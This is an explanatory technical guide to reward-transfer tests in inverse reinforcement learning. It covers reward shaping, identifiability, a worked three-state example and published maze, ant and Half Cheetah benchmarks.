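# How to test whether a learned reward transfers when an environment's dynamics change

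## What a reward-transfer test measures

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer the objective behind demonstrated behaviour. Its output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for wanting such a function. One is to reproduce the behaviour, in which case it hardly matters whether the reward matches the demonstrator's real aims. The other is to learn what those aims are.

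The usual argument for learning a reward, rather than copying behaviour by simpler means, is that a reward stays useful when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits this argument to the computer scientist Stuart Russell: even a slight change, such as more noise in the outcome of actions, can make a learned rule of behaviour useless, while the goal behind it stays the same and can guide the learning of a new rule. A reward-transfer test checks by experiment whether a learned reward does stay useful after a change. The test is fairly straightforward to run but harder to interpret, because a wrong reward can still produce good behaviour in the particular environment used for the test.

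### The basic concepts

The standard model is the Markov decision process. An agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a, and the rule that gives these probabilities is the environment's *dynamics*. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The *return* of a run adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

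R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. An *optimal* policy has the highest expected return of any policy. Reinforcement learning is the search for an optimal policy by trial and error when the reward is given.

*Demonstrations* are recorded sequences of states and actions from a demonstrator who can do the task. The most direct way to use them is *behavioral cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to pick the action the demonstrator picked in each state. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) also produces a policy that imitates the demonstrator, but trains it against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator misclassifies.

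An IRL method looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from some random error. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) introduced AIRL, which builds on the two-network scheme of GAIL. The formula for AIRL's discriminator contains an explicit reward term, which the experimenter can extract after training.

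GAIL trains its policy on the discriminator's output, but that discriminator is not a reliable reward for training a new policy. Fu and colleagues point out that, in principle, once the policy matches the demonstrator, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which gives a new policy nothing to optimize. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) adds a practical reason. By the end of training, the discriminator has spent many rounds on good policies and may no longer classify bad ones correctly, so it can give the wrong signal to a new policy, which starts out bad.

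### The test in five steps

Researchers had long judged learned rewards by training a policy on them and watching what it did. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method and credit Fu, Luo and Levine with refining it by training the policy in a changed environment.

1. **Learn a reward in the source environment.** The experimenters train a demonstrator on a *ground-truth reward* that they know and the IRL method never sees. The method gets only the demonstrations.
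2. **Freeze the learned reward.** From here on nobody updates it, and the demonstrator supplies no further examples. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the absence of demonstrations in the new setting an explicit condition of its transfer tasks.
3. **Change the dynamics.** This gives the *target environment*. The ground-truth reward stays as it was. Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a maze in one case and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" in another.
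4. **Re-optimize.** A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a new policy on the frozen reward, usually in the target environment. The number of environment steps and the tuning effort allowed for this make up the *re-optimization budget*.
5. **Score by the ground-truth reward.** The experimenters run the new policy in the target environment and add up the reward that the demonstrator was trained on.

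The number from step 5 means little without two comparisons. The first is *policy transfer*, which runs the policy learned in the source environment unchanged in the target. If it does as well as the re-optimized policy, the experiment gives no reason to prefer a reward to a copied policy. The second is the *oracle*, a policy trained in the target environment with the same kind of algorithm on the ground-truth reward. It serves as a practical ceiling, though its training can also fall short of the true optimum. For the disabled ant, Fu and colleagues report a return of 130.3 for their best learned reward, −58.8 for a GAIL policy carried over unchanged, and 315.5 for the oracle. The learned reward therefore did far better than the copied policy but achieved well under half the oracle's return.

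The theoretical counterpart of the gap to the oracle is *suboptimality*: the ground-truth value of the best policy in an environment, minus the ground-truth value of the policy that the learned reward leads to in the same environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

SubOpt(r, P) = V*(rᴱ) − V^π(rᴱ), both taken under dynamics P,

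where rᴱ is the demonstrator's reward and π is the optimal policy for the learned reward r under P. (Their values include a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the optimal policy unique.) They judge a reward by the largest suboptimality over a whole set of dynamics. An ordinary transfer test estimates this quantity for one P.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Testing transfer requires care because different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change any choice. And a demonstrator who always reaches the best outcome gives no evidence about how the other outcomes rank. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns the order A, C, B. Since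 both orders put A first, nobody notices the mistake as long as A is within reach.

More data does not help, because these rewards agree on everything the demonstrator does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) derives exactly which rewards remain possible with infinite data, for several models of the demonstrator. The most ambiguity remains when the demonstrator is optimal, since the reward in states it never visits can be anything that does not make a detour there worthwhile. A demonstrator who makes random errors, with worse errors rarer, reveals much more, because the error rates depend on how much better one action is than another. Even then, the data cannot reveal potential-based shaping, which the next part covers, or what the paper calls S′-redistribution, which is any change to the reward that keeps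 its average over next states the same for each state and action.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in either case. A learned reward that redistributes this as 2 for the first state and 0 for the second has the same average, so the demonstrator acts identically under both rewards. If the dynamics change so that the action leads to the first state nine times out of ten, the true average is still 1, but the learned average rises to 1.8. For a transition that never occurs in the source environment, the learned reward can be any number.

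Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of expected rewards on the state-action pairs whose dynamics differ between source and target, some reward fits the source behaviour perfectly and has exactly those expected values in the target. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a companion result about a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Two rewards that fit the same source behaviour can be at distance 1 in the target, even when the dynamics differ in only one state. A small change in the dynamics therefore does not guarantee a small error.

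Both theorems concern the worst reward that the data allow, and a given algorithm may well learn a better one. The first also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it doesn't vary across next states, so there is nothing to average over and redistribution is impossible. Narrowing the class of rewards is therefore one way to avoid the problem. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses another, which is to collect demonstrations under at least two sufficiently different dynamics.

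### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give an exact form for the ambiguity that matters most for transfer tests, though they had a different purpose. They wanted to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward, without changing what the agent would finally learn to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of how hints can go badly wrong. The designers of a simulated bicycle rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

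The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add the discounted difference in potential to each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that R and R′ have the same optimal policies for any function Φ. If γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state that gives no further reward. When the discounted rewards along a run are added up, the +γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next, which the discount has multiplied by the same γ. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and no policy can influence it. Klassen proves the theorem using the optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), which is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so their order doesn't change.

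This argument does not depend on the transition probabilities. If the shaping term takes its Φ(s′) from the state the agent actually reaches, adding the term leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, so its presence in a learned reward does not harm transfer. Gleave and colleagues accordingly treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by shaping of this kind and a positive scale factor. Conversely, an added term of any other form will change which policies are optimal for some reward and some dynamics. The course notes *Reward Shaping* mention that the 1999 proof of this converse assumes "complete" transition dynamics, and that Porteus had described transformations preserving the optimal policy as early as 1975.

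The trouble starts when the learned reward has no slot for the next state. Many IRL methods learn a function of state and action, r(s, a). In a deterministic source environment, where action a in state s always leads to T(s, a), such a function can hold a shaping term all the same:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

As long as T describes where actions lead, this is ordinary shaping and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But step 2 freezes T along with everything else, so in the target environment the formula still credits each action with the potential of the state it led to in the source environment. Fu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both trace the failure of learned rewards under new dynamics to this term. If the dynamics are random, the same problem arises because the formula uses an average of Φ over the source environment's next states. This amounts to shaping followed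 by the redistribution that Skalse and colleagues describe.

Suppose the potential Φ(s) is the best return obtainable from s in the source environment. The shaped reward is then zero for the best action in each state and, for any other action, minus the return lost by taking it. This function is known as the advantage, and Fu and colleagues show that their method converges to it when nothing restricts the form of the reward. It is a valid reward for the source environment, but elsewhere it mostly rewards the agent for imitating the demonstrator, so learning it is in effect behavioral cloning. In randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, they found that a reward learned in this form led to performance only marginally better than random once they drew a new transition matrix, while a *state-only reward*, which depends only on the current state, led to optimal performance.

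### Three states and two swapped actions

The appendix to Fu and colleagues' paper has an example small enough to check by hand. Their example uses a discount of 1, but the version here uses 0.9 to keep the returns finite.

The example has three states, S, A and B, and the agent starts in S. In the source environment, action a leads from S to A and action b leads from S to B. The only move from A or B is back to S. Returning from A gives a reward of +1, returning from B gives −1, and leaving S gives 0. Suppose we shape this reward with the potentials Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, and store the result by state and action. Action a in S then gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the return from A gets 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0.

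| Step | Ground-truth reward | Shaped reward, stored by state and action |
|---|---|---|
| In S, take a | 0 | +0.9 |
| In S, take b | 0 | −0.9 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

In the source environment, the best policy under either column is to take action a every time. Its ground-truth return is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, and its return under the shaped reward is the same. No number of demonstrations from this environment would favour one column over the other.

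The target environment swaps the effects of the two actions, so a now leads to B and b to A. The frozen table still lists +0.9 for a and −0.9 for b. A new policy that optimizes it therefore takes a, lands in B and receives the true penalty each time. Its ground-truth return is −4.74. The oracle takes b and gets +4.74, so the suboptimality is about 9.47, the largest possible in this environment.

Policy transfer also gives −4.74, since the old policy takes action a as well, so learning and re-optimizing a reward gained nothing over copying the old policy. The return under the *learned* reward is +4.74 in the target environment, the same as in the source. An experimenter who looked only at that return would conclude that the new policy had solved the task, which is why step 5 has to use the ground-truth reward.

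If the learned reward had computed its shaping term from the real next state, the swap would have done no damage. Taking a would lead to B and pay 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, taking b would lead to A and pay +0.9, and the new policy would correctly switch to b. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that Fu and colleagues draw from the example, which says that a reward that works under all dynamics must be a function of the state only. The example does establish this for rewards that depend on the action. For rewards that depend on the next state, the theorem seems too strong as worded, because properly computed shaping depends on s′ and, by the 1999 result, preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics.

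### Recovery and chance transfer

*Reward recovery* means that the learned reward equals the ground-truth reward up to changes that alter no optimal policy under any of the dynamics considered. Positive scaling and shaping on the real next state are allowed. A shaping term built on the source environment's transitions is allowed only if it alters no optimal policy under those dynamics. The closest term in the literature is Fu and colleagues' *disentangled reward*, which yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. Both definitions depend on the set of dynamics, so a claim of recovery that does not name its dynamics is hard to assess.

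*Chance transfer* is a high ground-truth return in one target environment from a reward that was not recovered. It happens easily. Suppose the actions in the three-state example are unreliable instead of swapped, so that each leads to the wrong state one time in five. The frozen table still favours a, which is now the right choice. The agent receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average each time it returns to S, for a total of about 2.84, the same as the oracle. The table therefore scores 100% of the ceiling, even though it was as wrong as possible after the swap.

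In that case, comparing with policy transfer would reveal the problem, because the old policy also scores 2.84, but the comparison will not always do so. Suppose the agent of Gleave and colleagues, which has learned to rank the states A, C, B when the user ranks them A, B, C, lives in a maze. The experimenters move a wall across the path to A but leave a detour open. A cloned policy runs into the wall. A policy trained on the learned reward takes the detour and reaches A, so it beats policy transfer by a wide margin and matches the oracle. Experimenters would report this as a success. But if A then closes altogether, the agent heads for C, the state the user likes least.

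In both cases, the learned reward affects the score only through the policy that re-optimization produces, so all rewards that share an optimal policy in the target environment get the same score there (given an optimizer that finds it). A perfect score shows that the learned reward shares an optimal policy with the true reward, which can be true of a very large group of rewards. Gleave and colleagues describe the limiting case, an environment that moves to a random next state whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same expected return there, so every reward has zero suboptimality, including the exact opposite of the true one. A reward is much less likely to score well by luck on the worst-case measure that Villin and colleagues use, which takes the highest suboptimality across a set of environments. The shaped table has a suboptimality of 0 in the original three-state environment,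 0 in the unreliable one and 9.47 in the swapped one, so its worst-case score is 9.47.

A poor score is also ambiguous. The reward may be wrong, or it may be right and the reinforcement-learning algorithm may have failed to optimize it, which Gleave and colleagues count as a false negative of the rollout method. Comparison with the oracle helps only partly. If the algorithm also fails to learn the task from the true reward, the algorithm is more likely to be at fault. But two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. The 1999 work on shaping aimed to make learning easier without changing the optimal policy.

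How much it matters that a reward transferred by chance depends on what the reward is for. A reward that works for the wrong reasons is acceptable if a team will deploy its robot only in the target environment it tested. The team needs more than that if it expects to use the reward in a third environment, as does anyone who wants to infer the demonstrator's aims from the reward, which is the second of Skalse and Abate's motives.

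## Environments and perturbations in use

The environments in published tests are harder to analyze than the three-state example, where every return could be worked out by hand. They differ mainly in what the experimenters change between source and target. Experimenters may replace the table of transition probabilities, move the walls of a maze, damage a simulated robot, or alter a physical constant such as gravity. The meaning of a good score depends on what the agent observes and controls, what the ground-truth reward favors, and how a copied policy behaves after the change.

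### Redrawn transition probabilities

The simplest published test uses the random decision processes in which Fu and colleagues compared state-only rewards with rewards that also depend on the action. Each process has 16 states and 4 actions. The agent observes its state and always starts in state 1. The ground-truth reward is 1.0 for taking any action in state 0, so the task is to reach state 0 quickly and return to it often. To create the target environment, Fu and colleagues draw a new transition matrix at random and keep the reward. They find policies by soft value iteration, which computes the best policy (with a bonus for randomness) from the known transition table, so a poor score can't result from an unreliable reinforcement-learning algorithm.

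Fu and colleagues do not report how a copied policy performs in this test, but it's easy to work out. The new matrix is independent of the old one, so knowing that an action used to lead towards state 0 gives no information about where it leads now. Averaged over many draws, the copied policy does no better than one chosen at random. No other perturbation in use changes as much, since only the states and their rewards carry over.

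The test also suits state-only rewards unusually well. The true reward depends only on the state, so a learner restricted to state-only rewards can represent it. Fu and colleagues also prove that a state-only reward with the correct optimal policy in one environment must equal the true reward up to an added constant, if the dynamics meet what they call the decomposability condition. This condition requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

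The reason for the condition is easiest to see with deterministic dynamics. Suppose the learned reward contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) but may depend only on s. The term must then be the same for every action, so all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. Links between states extend this equality to the whole environment, so Φ is constant and the shaping only adds a constant to every reward. With random transitions, only the average potential of the next state has to be equal across actions. But 16 states with 4 actions each give 48 such equations for 16 unknown potentials, and a randomly drawn transition matrix will almost always leave only the constant solution.

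The three-state example from the previous section fails the condition because no state leads both to S and to A or B. A state-only reward can therefore fit the source perfectly and still be wrong. Let Φ(S) = 1, Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 0 and the discount be 0.9. The shaped reward is −1 in S, 1.9 in A and −0.1 in B, while the true values are 0, 1 and −1. Suppose the target environment blocks the move to A and lets the agent wait in S. Waiting is then optimal, with a true return of 0. Under the shaped reward, waiting forever is worth −10 and alternating between S and B is worth about −5.74, so the new policy goes to B and collects a true return of −4.74. Success in the random processes therefore does not show that restricting the reward to states is enough in every environment.

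### Moved walls

In the second test by Fu and colleagues, a point mass moves in two dimensions towards a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall is on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target, and the goal stays in the same place. The paper doesn't list the agent's observations or actions, or give a formula for the reward. Its scores suggest a penalty for every step spent away from the goal, since a policy trained on the true reward scores −8.45 and the policies that fail score between about −30 and −42.

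A copied policy takes the old route and runs into the wall. Unlike the redrawn matrix, this change leaves most of the dynamics intact, so pushing right still moves the agent right unless a wall is in the way. It works as a test because it blocks the demonstrator's path. A learned reward that favors the demonstrator's actions also sends the agent down the blocked path. Fu and colleagues report that this happened with their state-action rewards.

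The new route also passes through positions that the demonstrator never visited. The learned reward at those positions depends on how the network extrapolates and on where the imitating policy wandered during training. Fu and colleagues plotted their state-only reward over the maze and found little shaping in it. On the project page, Fu, Luo and Levine conclude that the reward works wherever the wall is. The plot makes this plausible, but they tested only one new layout, and a set of random mazes would test the claim better.

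### Disabled legs

The third test changes the agent's body. In the source environment, the simulated ant has to run forwards. In the target environment, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs. The demonstrator's sideways gait no longer works, because the damaged ant has to turn before it can make progress. According to the project page, the policy trained on the learned reward makes the ant turn around and crawl backwards, pushing with the legs that still work. The copied policy, which Fu and colleagues describe as near-optimal on the intact ant, did not move the damaged ant forward at all.

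The table gives all the maze and ant scores. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Fu and colleagues used throughout both tasks. Each score is a mean over five runs, and the paper gives no measure of spread.

| Method | What the learned reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
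|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, re-optimized | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, re-optimized | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, re-optimized | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, re-optimized | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the ground-truth reward (oracle) | Not learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL comes within 0.37 of the oracle. The state-action version scores −31.2, slightly worse than the copied policy's −29.9, though without a measure of spread we can't tell whether the difference is real. Either way, re-optimizing the state-action reward did no better than copying the policy.

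The two GAN-GCL rows should not count as evidence about state-only rewards. Fu and colleagues found that GAN-GCL performs poorly even at learning a reward for the original task, so its failure in the target environment may have nothing to do with the change in dynamics. On an imitation benchmark with an intact ant, it scored 460.6, while the demonstrator scored 1,537.9.

With Fu and colleagues' state-only reward, the ant learns to crawl in the right direction after the dynamics change, which no other learned reward achieved, but its return stays far below the oracle's. Their summary that state-only rewards produce "optimal or near-optimal behavior" after the change is therefore fair for the maze and the random processes but too strong for the ant.

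### Learning from two damaged robots

In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) extended the damaged-ant test by learning one reward from two source environments and testing it in a third. Legs 1 and 2 are disabled in one source, and legs 0 and 3 in the other. The target has either legs 1 and 3 or legs 0 and 2 disabled. They ran a similar experiment with the Half Cheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. Its rear leg is disabled in one source, its front leg in the other, and neither in the target.

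The agent observes the standard joint positions and velocities for these tasks, which total 27 numbers for the ant and 17 for the Half Cheetah. The policy still sends commands to every joint, but a disabled leg does not respond. Gui and Doshi's method, TraIRL, trains a network to compress the states from both sources into 16 numbers for the ant and 10 for the Half Cheetah. The reward depends only on this compressed description. The idea is that the torso's motion looks much the same whichever legs are disabled, so a reward based on it should transfer.

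The demonstrations were 50 recorded runs for each source. In the target, the experimenters trained a new policy on the frozen reward with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and scored the policy by the true reward over 10 episodes. An earlier version of *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) specifies that the new policy starts from scratch. The comparison methods are AIRL-ME, which extends AIRL to several environments, and RIME and I2L, two imitation methods designed to handle changed dynamics. The "expert" in each column is a policy trained on the true reward in that column's environment, so in the target columns it is the oracle. Scores are rounded to whole numbers.

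| Half Cheetah | Source: rear leg disabled | Source: front leg disabled | Target: no leg disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME | 4,015 | 3,905 | 3,726 |
| RIME | 4,272 | 4,129 | 4,061 |
| I2L | 4,396 | 4,519 | 4,513 |
| TraIRL | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| Expert | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

| Ant | Source: legs 1, 2 disabled | Source: legs 0, 3 disabled | Target: legs 1, 3 disabled | Target: legs 0, 2 disabled |
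|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME | 2,390 | 2,231 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| RIME | 2,682 | 2,708 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| I2L | 2,831 | 2,787 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 2,714 | 2,937 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 3,312 | 3,304 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

TraIRL scores highest in all three target environments, but not in every source environment. The reported standard deviations for the four learning methods are all below 100, but they appear to measure variation between test episodes. If so, they are weak evidence of how much the result would change if the reward were learned again.

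Rewards learned from a single source did much worse. A reward learned with the rear leg disabled gave a score of 4,867 in its own environment but only 533 when the front leg was disabled instead. In the other direction, the score fell from 5,319 to 832. TraIRL's reward depends only on states, so these drops suggest that leaving actions out of a reward is not enough to make it transfer. Gui and Doshi explain that a method that matches the demonstrator's distribution of states can learn a reward specific to that distribution. A robot with other legs disabled passes through different states, where the reward may be a poor guide.

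The Half Cheetah result also depends heavily on one training setting, the weight of a penalty that keeps the discriminator smooth. Lowering the weight from 10 to 1 raises the source scores to 4,646 and 4,602 but reduces the target score from the 5,835 in the table to 3,228, below all three comparison methods. A researcher who tuned this weight by source performance, the only performance visible before the transfer, would therefore have chosen 1 over 10. The paper also reports its main target score inconsistently. In the analysis of a second setting, the score for the chosen value is 5,835 in the table but 4,746 in the text. The lower score would still put TraIRL ahead of I2L, but by a much smaller margin.

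Transfer fails in one of Gui and Doshi's target environments. One source disables legs 0 and 1, and the other disables legs 0 and 3. The target disables legs 1, 2 and 3, leaving only leg 0, which worked in neither source. TraIRL scores 152 and the other methods score between 131 and 169, while the expert reaches 1,655. TraIRL assumes that good behaviour in source and target looks similar in the compressed description, and Gui and Doshi attribute the failure to a violation of this assumption.

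The failure also suggests that the method did not recover the true reward from this pair of sources. The true reward does not depend on which leg pushes, and the expert shows that a policy can learn the task from it. An equivalent learned reward should have worked too, unless it was much harder to optimize. This result doesn't settle what TraIRL learned from the pair in the main table, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of target.

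A further experiment transferred the reward from the ant to the Half Cheetah. The method scored 5,379 when it also received one expert trajectory from the target. Without the trajectory it scored 4,822, but the experimenters had to specify that high forward speed was the goal. Both versions therefore used information about the target task that was not in the frozen reward.

### Gravity, mass and friction

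Physical constants are convenient to vary because a single number controls the size of the change, but most work that varies them tests something other than a learned reward.

In *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), which introduced I2L, the learner trains in a simulator with lower gravity, a denser and so heavier body, or higher friction than the demonstrator's. Throughout training, it uses one demonstration of 1,000 states, without actions. A good score shows that the learner can imitate a demonstrator under different physics, but gives no evidence about whether a reward frozen before this training would transfer.

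*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) illustrates a difficulty with imitating state transitions, using a grid where the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. If the demonstrator moves diagonally, the learner cannot reproduce any of its steps, so trying to match the demonstrator's pairs of successive states is futile. A frozen reward that depends on the next state would face a related problem in this grid, because it would have to score horizontal and vertical steps that never occurred in the demonstrations.

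*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022), which introduced RIME, tests finished policies. In its gravity experiments, it trains a policy with samples from a few environments, then runs it at 21 settings from 50% to 150% of normal gravity, in steps of 5%. It reports the mean and minimum return over that range. With three training environments, for example, RIME had a mean of 3,164.4 and a minimum of 2,315.5 on one of the tasks. The paper does not train a new policy at the test settings, so these results measure how robust a policy is. In the two-environment case, training covered both ends of the range, so the settings in between require only interpolation.

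These results still matter for reward-transfer tests. If one policy can run well at both 0.5 and 1.5 times normal gravity, then changing gravity within that range may not show much about whether a learned reward transfers. The effect of gravity also depends on the robot. The same paper describes the performance of the Hopper, a one-legged robot, as highly sensitive to gravity, which makes it a promising candidate for a transfer test.

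*ODRL* (2024) is probably the largest ready-made collection of changed environments. It is a benchmark for off-dynamics reinforcement learning, in which an agent knows the reward and tries to use experience from one environment to learn a policy for another with different dynamics. The benchmark has 80 locomotion tasks, 20 for each robot: 4 with changed friction, 4 with changed gravity, 6 with restricted joints and 6 with resized limbs or torsos. Resizing doesn't change the state or action spaces, so a reward-transfer test can still apply a frozen reward to the new robot's states.

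*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some of the exact settings. Friction is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its source value. A gravity factor of 0.5 means a downward acceleration of 4.905 instead of 9.81 m/s². Changes to joints and bodies come in easy, medium and hard versions, and harder joint changes allow less rotation. Neither paper involves reward learning, but an experimenter could train demonstrators in the unmodified environment, learn a reward from their behaviour, freeze it, and then optimize a policy for that reward in the modified environment.

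| Work | What changes | What the learner brings to the changed environment | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Transition matrix, walls, legs | A frozen learned reward | The reward worked after re-optimization |
| Gui and Doshi | Which legs work | A frozen reward from two sources | The reward worked after re-optimization |
| *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* | Gravity, density, friction | A demonstration | The learner could still imitate |
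| *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* | Gravity, 50% to 150% | A finished policy | The policy was robust |
| *ODRL* | Friction, gravity, joints, body size | The true reward and source experience | The agent adapted with the reward given |

### Changes of goal, start and appearance

Papers on transfer often use "generalization" to cover tests of several kinds of change. Only some of these changes alter the dynamics, and scores on the other tests need to be interpreted differently.

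Moving a wall in a maze changes the dynamics, while moving the goal changes the reward. If the reward was tied to fixed positions, even a perfectly recovered reward will send the agent to the old goal, so failure to reach the new one is the correct result. However, if the agent observes the goal's coordinates, they are part of the state, and moving the goal only changes the starting state.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the PEMIRL method, covers changes in both goal and dynamics. PEMIRL learns from demonstrations of many tasks and uses that experience to infer a reward for a new but structurally similar task. This counts as a change of goal, since a new task calls for a new reward. The paper also tests changed dynamics by re-optimizing an inferred reward in a maze with a shifted barrier and on an ant with disabled legs. Only these dynamics experiments show whether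 a fixed reward still works under new dynamics.

In Gui and Doshi's assistive-robot experiment, the sources are two versions of a task in which a robot arm feeds a person, who sits still in one and has tremors in the other. In the target task, the arm has to scratch an itch. Because the goal is different, the experimenters added a bonus for reaching the new goal states to the rewards learned by their own method, TraIRL, and the comparison methods. With the bonus, TraIRL scored −3.82 and the expert −1.18. Without it, TraIRL scored −20.13, slightly worse than I2L at −19.55. TraIRL's learned reward evidently helped when combined with the bonus, since I2L with the same bonus reached only −10.07. But most of the information about what to do in the new task came from the bonus the experimenters added.

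Some studies change the goal and the dynamics together. In *ConTraIRL* (2026), the learned reward is the sum of a dynamics part and a goal part, and the target combines dynamics and a goal that did not occur together in the sources. The method learns the dynamics part from demonstrations under the target's dynamics with other goals. Success would therefore show that the method can recombine what it has seen, but not that a reward works under dynamics nobody demonstrated.

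Changing the starting state does not change the transition rule, so a policy that was optimal from every state remains optimal. A copied policy that fails from a new start had not learned what to do there. Suppose four demonstrations lead to the centre of an open plane, and the test starts the agent in a region that none of them crossed. A reward that is high only along the four paths gives the agent little guidance there. This test is useful for detecting a reward that generalizes badly, but it cannot detect a shaping term tied to the old transitions, because those transitions still hold.

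Changing an environment's appearance leaves its dynamics the same. For example, repainting the walls of a maze that the agent sees through a camera doesn't change which movements are possible, so a failure points to the network that interprets the image. Experimenters who want to test transfer to new dynamics should hold the goal, starting state and appearance fixed, or vary them in separate runs.

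### Three admission checks

Three checks can establish whether a pair of environments is suitable for testing a learned reward. None of them needs a learned reward, so experimenters can run them in advance.

1. **Policy transfer fails.** A policy that does well in the source should do clearly worse than the oracle in the target. Otherwise, the test cannot show an advantage over copying.
2. **The oracle succeeds.** A policy trained on the ground-truth reward in the target should accomplish the task by some standard other than its own score, such as reaching the goal. If the damage makes the task impossible, or the algorithm can't solve it, all rewards will look equally bad.
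3. **The ground-truth reward keeps its meaning.** The formula should still measure what it measured in the source. A change to the robot or its surroundings can distort a reward even when nobody edits the formula.

The maze passes all three tests. The policy copied with GAIL scores −29.9, against −8.45 for the oracle. Fu and colleagues say that GAIL had learned the task in the source maze, so the change probably caused the failure. Testing the demonstrator's own policy in the changed maze would remove any doubt. State-only AIRL consistently reached the goal and scored −8.82, so the oracle, which scored higher, very likely reached it too. The goal hasn't moved, and reaching it means the same as before.

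The ant clearly passes the first check, since the copied policy scores far below the oracle. It probably passes the second, because the oracle's positive score suggests real forward movement, though the distance covered would be better evidence. The third check is more problematic for the ant.

In the standard version of the Ant task, the reward is forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus costs that include one for the sum of the squared motor commands. Forward speed is no problem for a state-only reward, because the state includes the speed of the torso. The cost of the commands is. It depends on the action, so no function of the state can express it exactly. Fu and colleagues do not print the formula for their ant, but their scores hint at a cost of this kind. They report that the failed policies do not move forward at all, and a robot that merely stood still without paying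 any cost would score about zero, not −41 to −59. (Moving backwards could also explain the negative scores.)

Such a cost matters more after the change, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, moves at speed ka, and receives a reward of ka − 0.5a². In the source, k = 1, and the best effort is a = 1, for a reward of 0.5. A learned reward that counts only speed also leads to a = 1, so ignoring the cost loses nothing and no demonstration would reveal the omission. In the target, damaged legs reduce k to 0.4, and the best effort is 0.4, for a reward of 0.08. The agent that counts only speed still chooses a = 1 and receives −0.1, even though its learned reward is right about speed.

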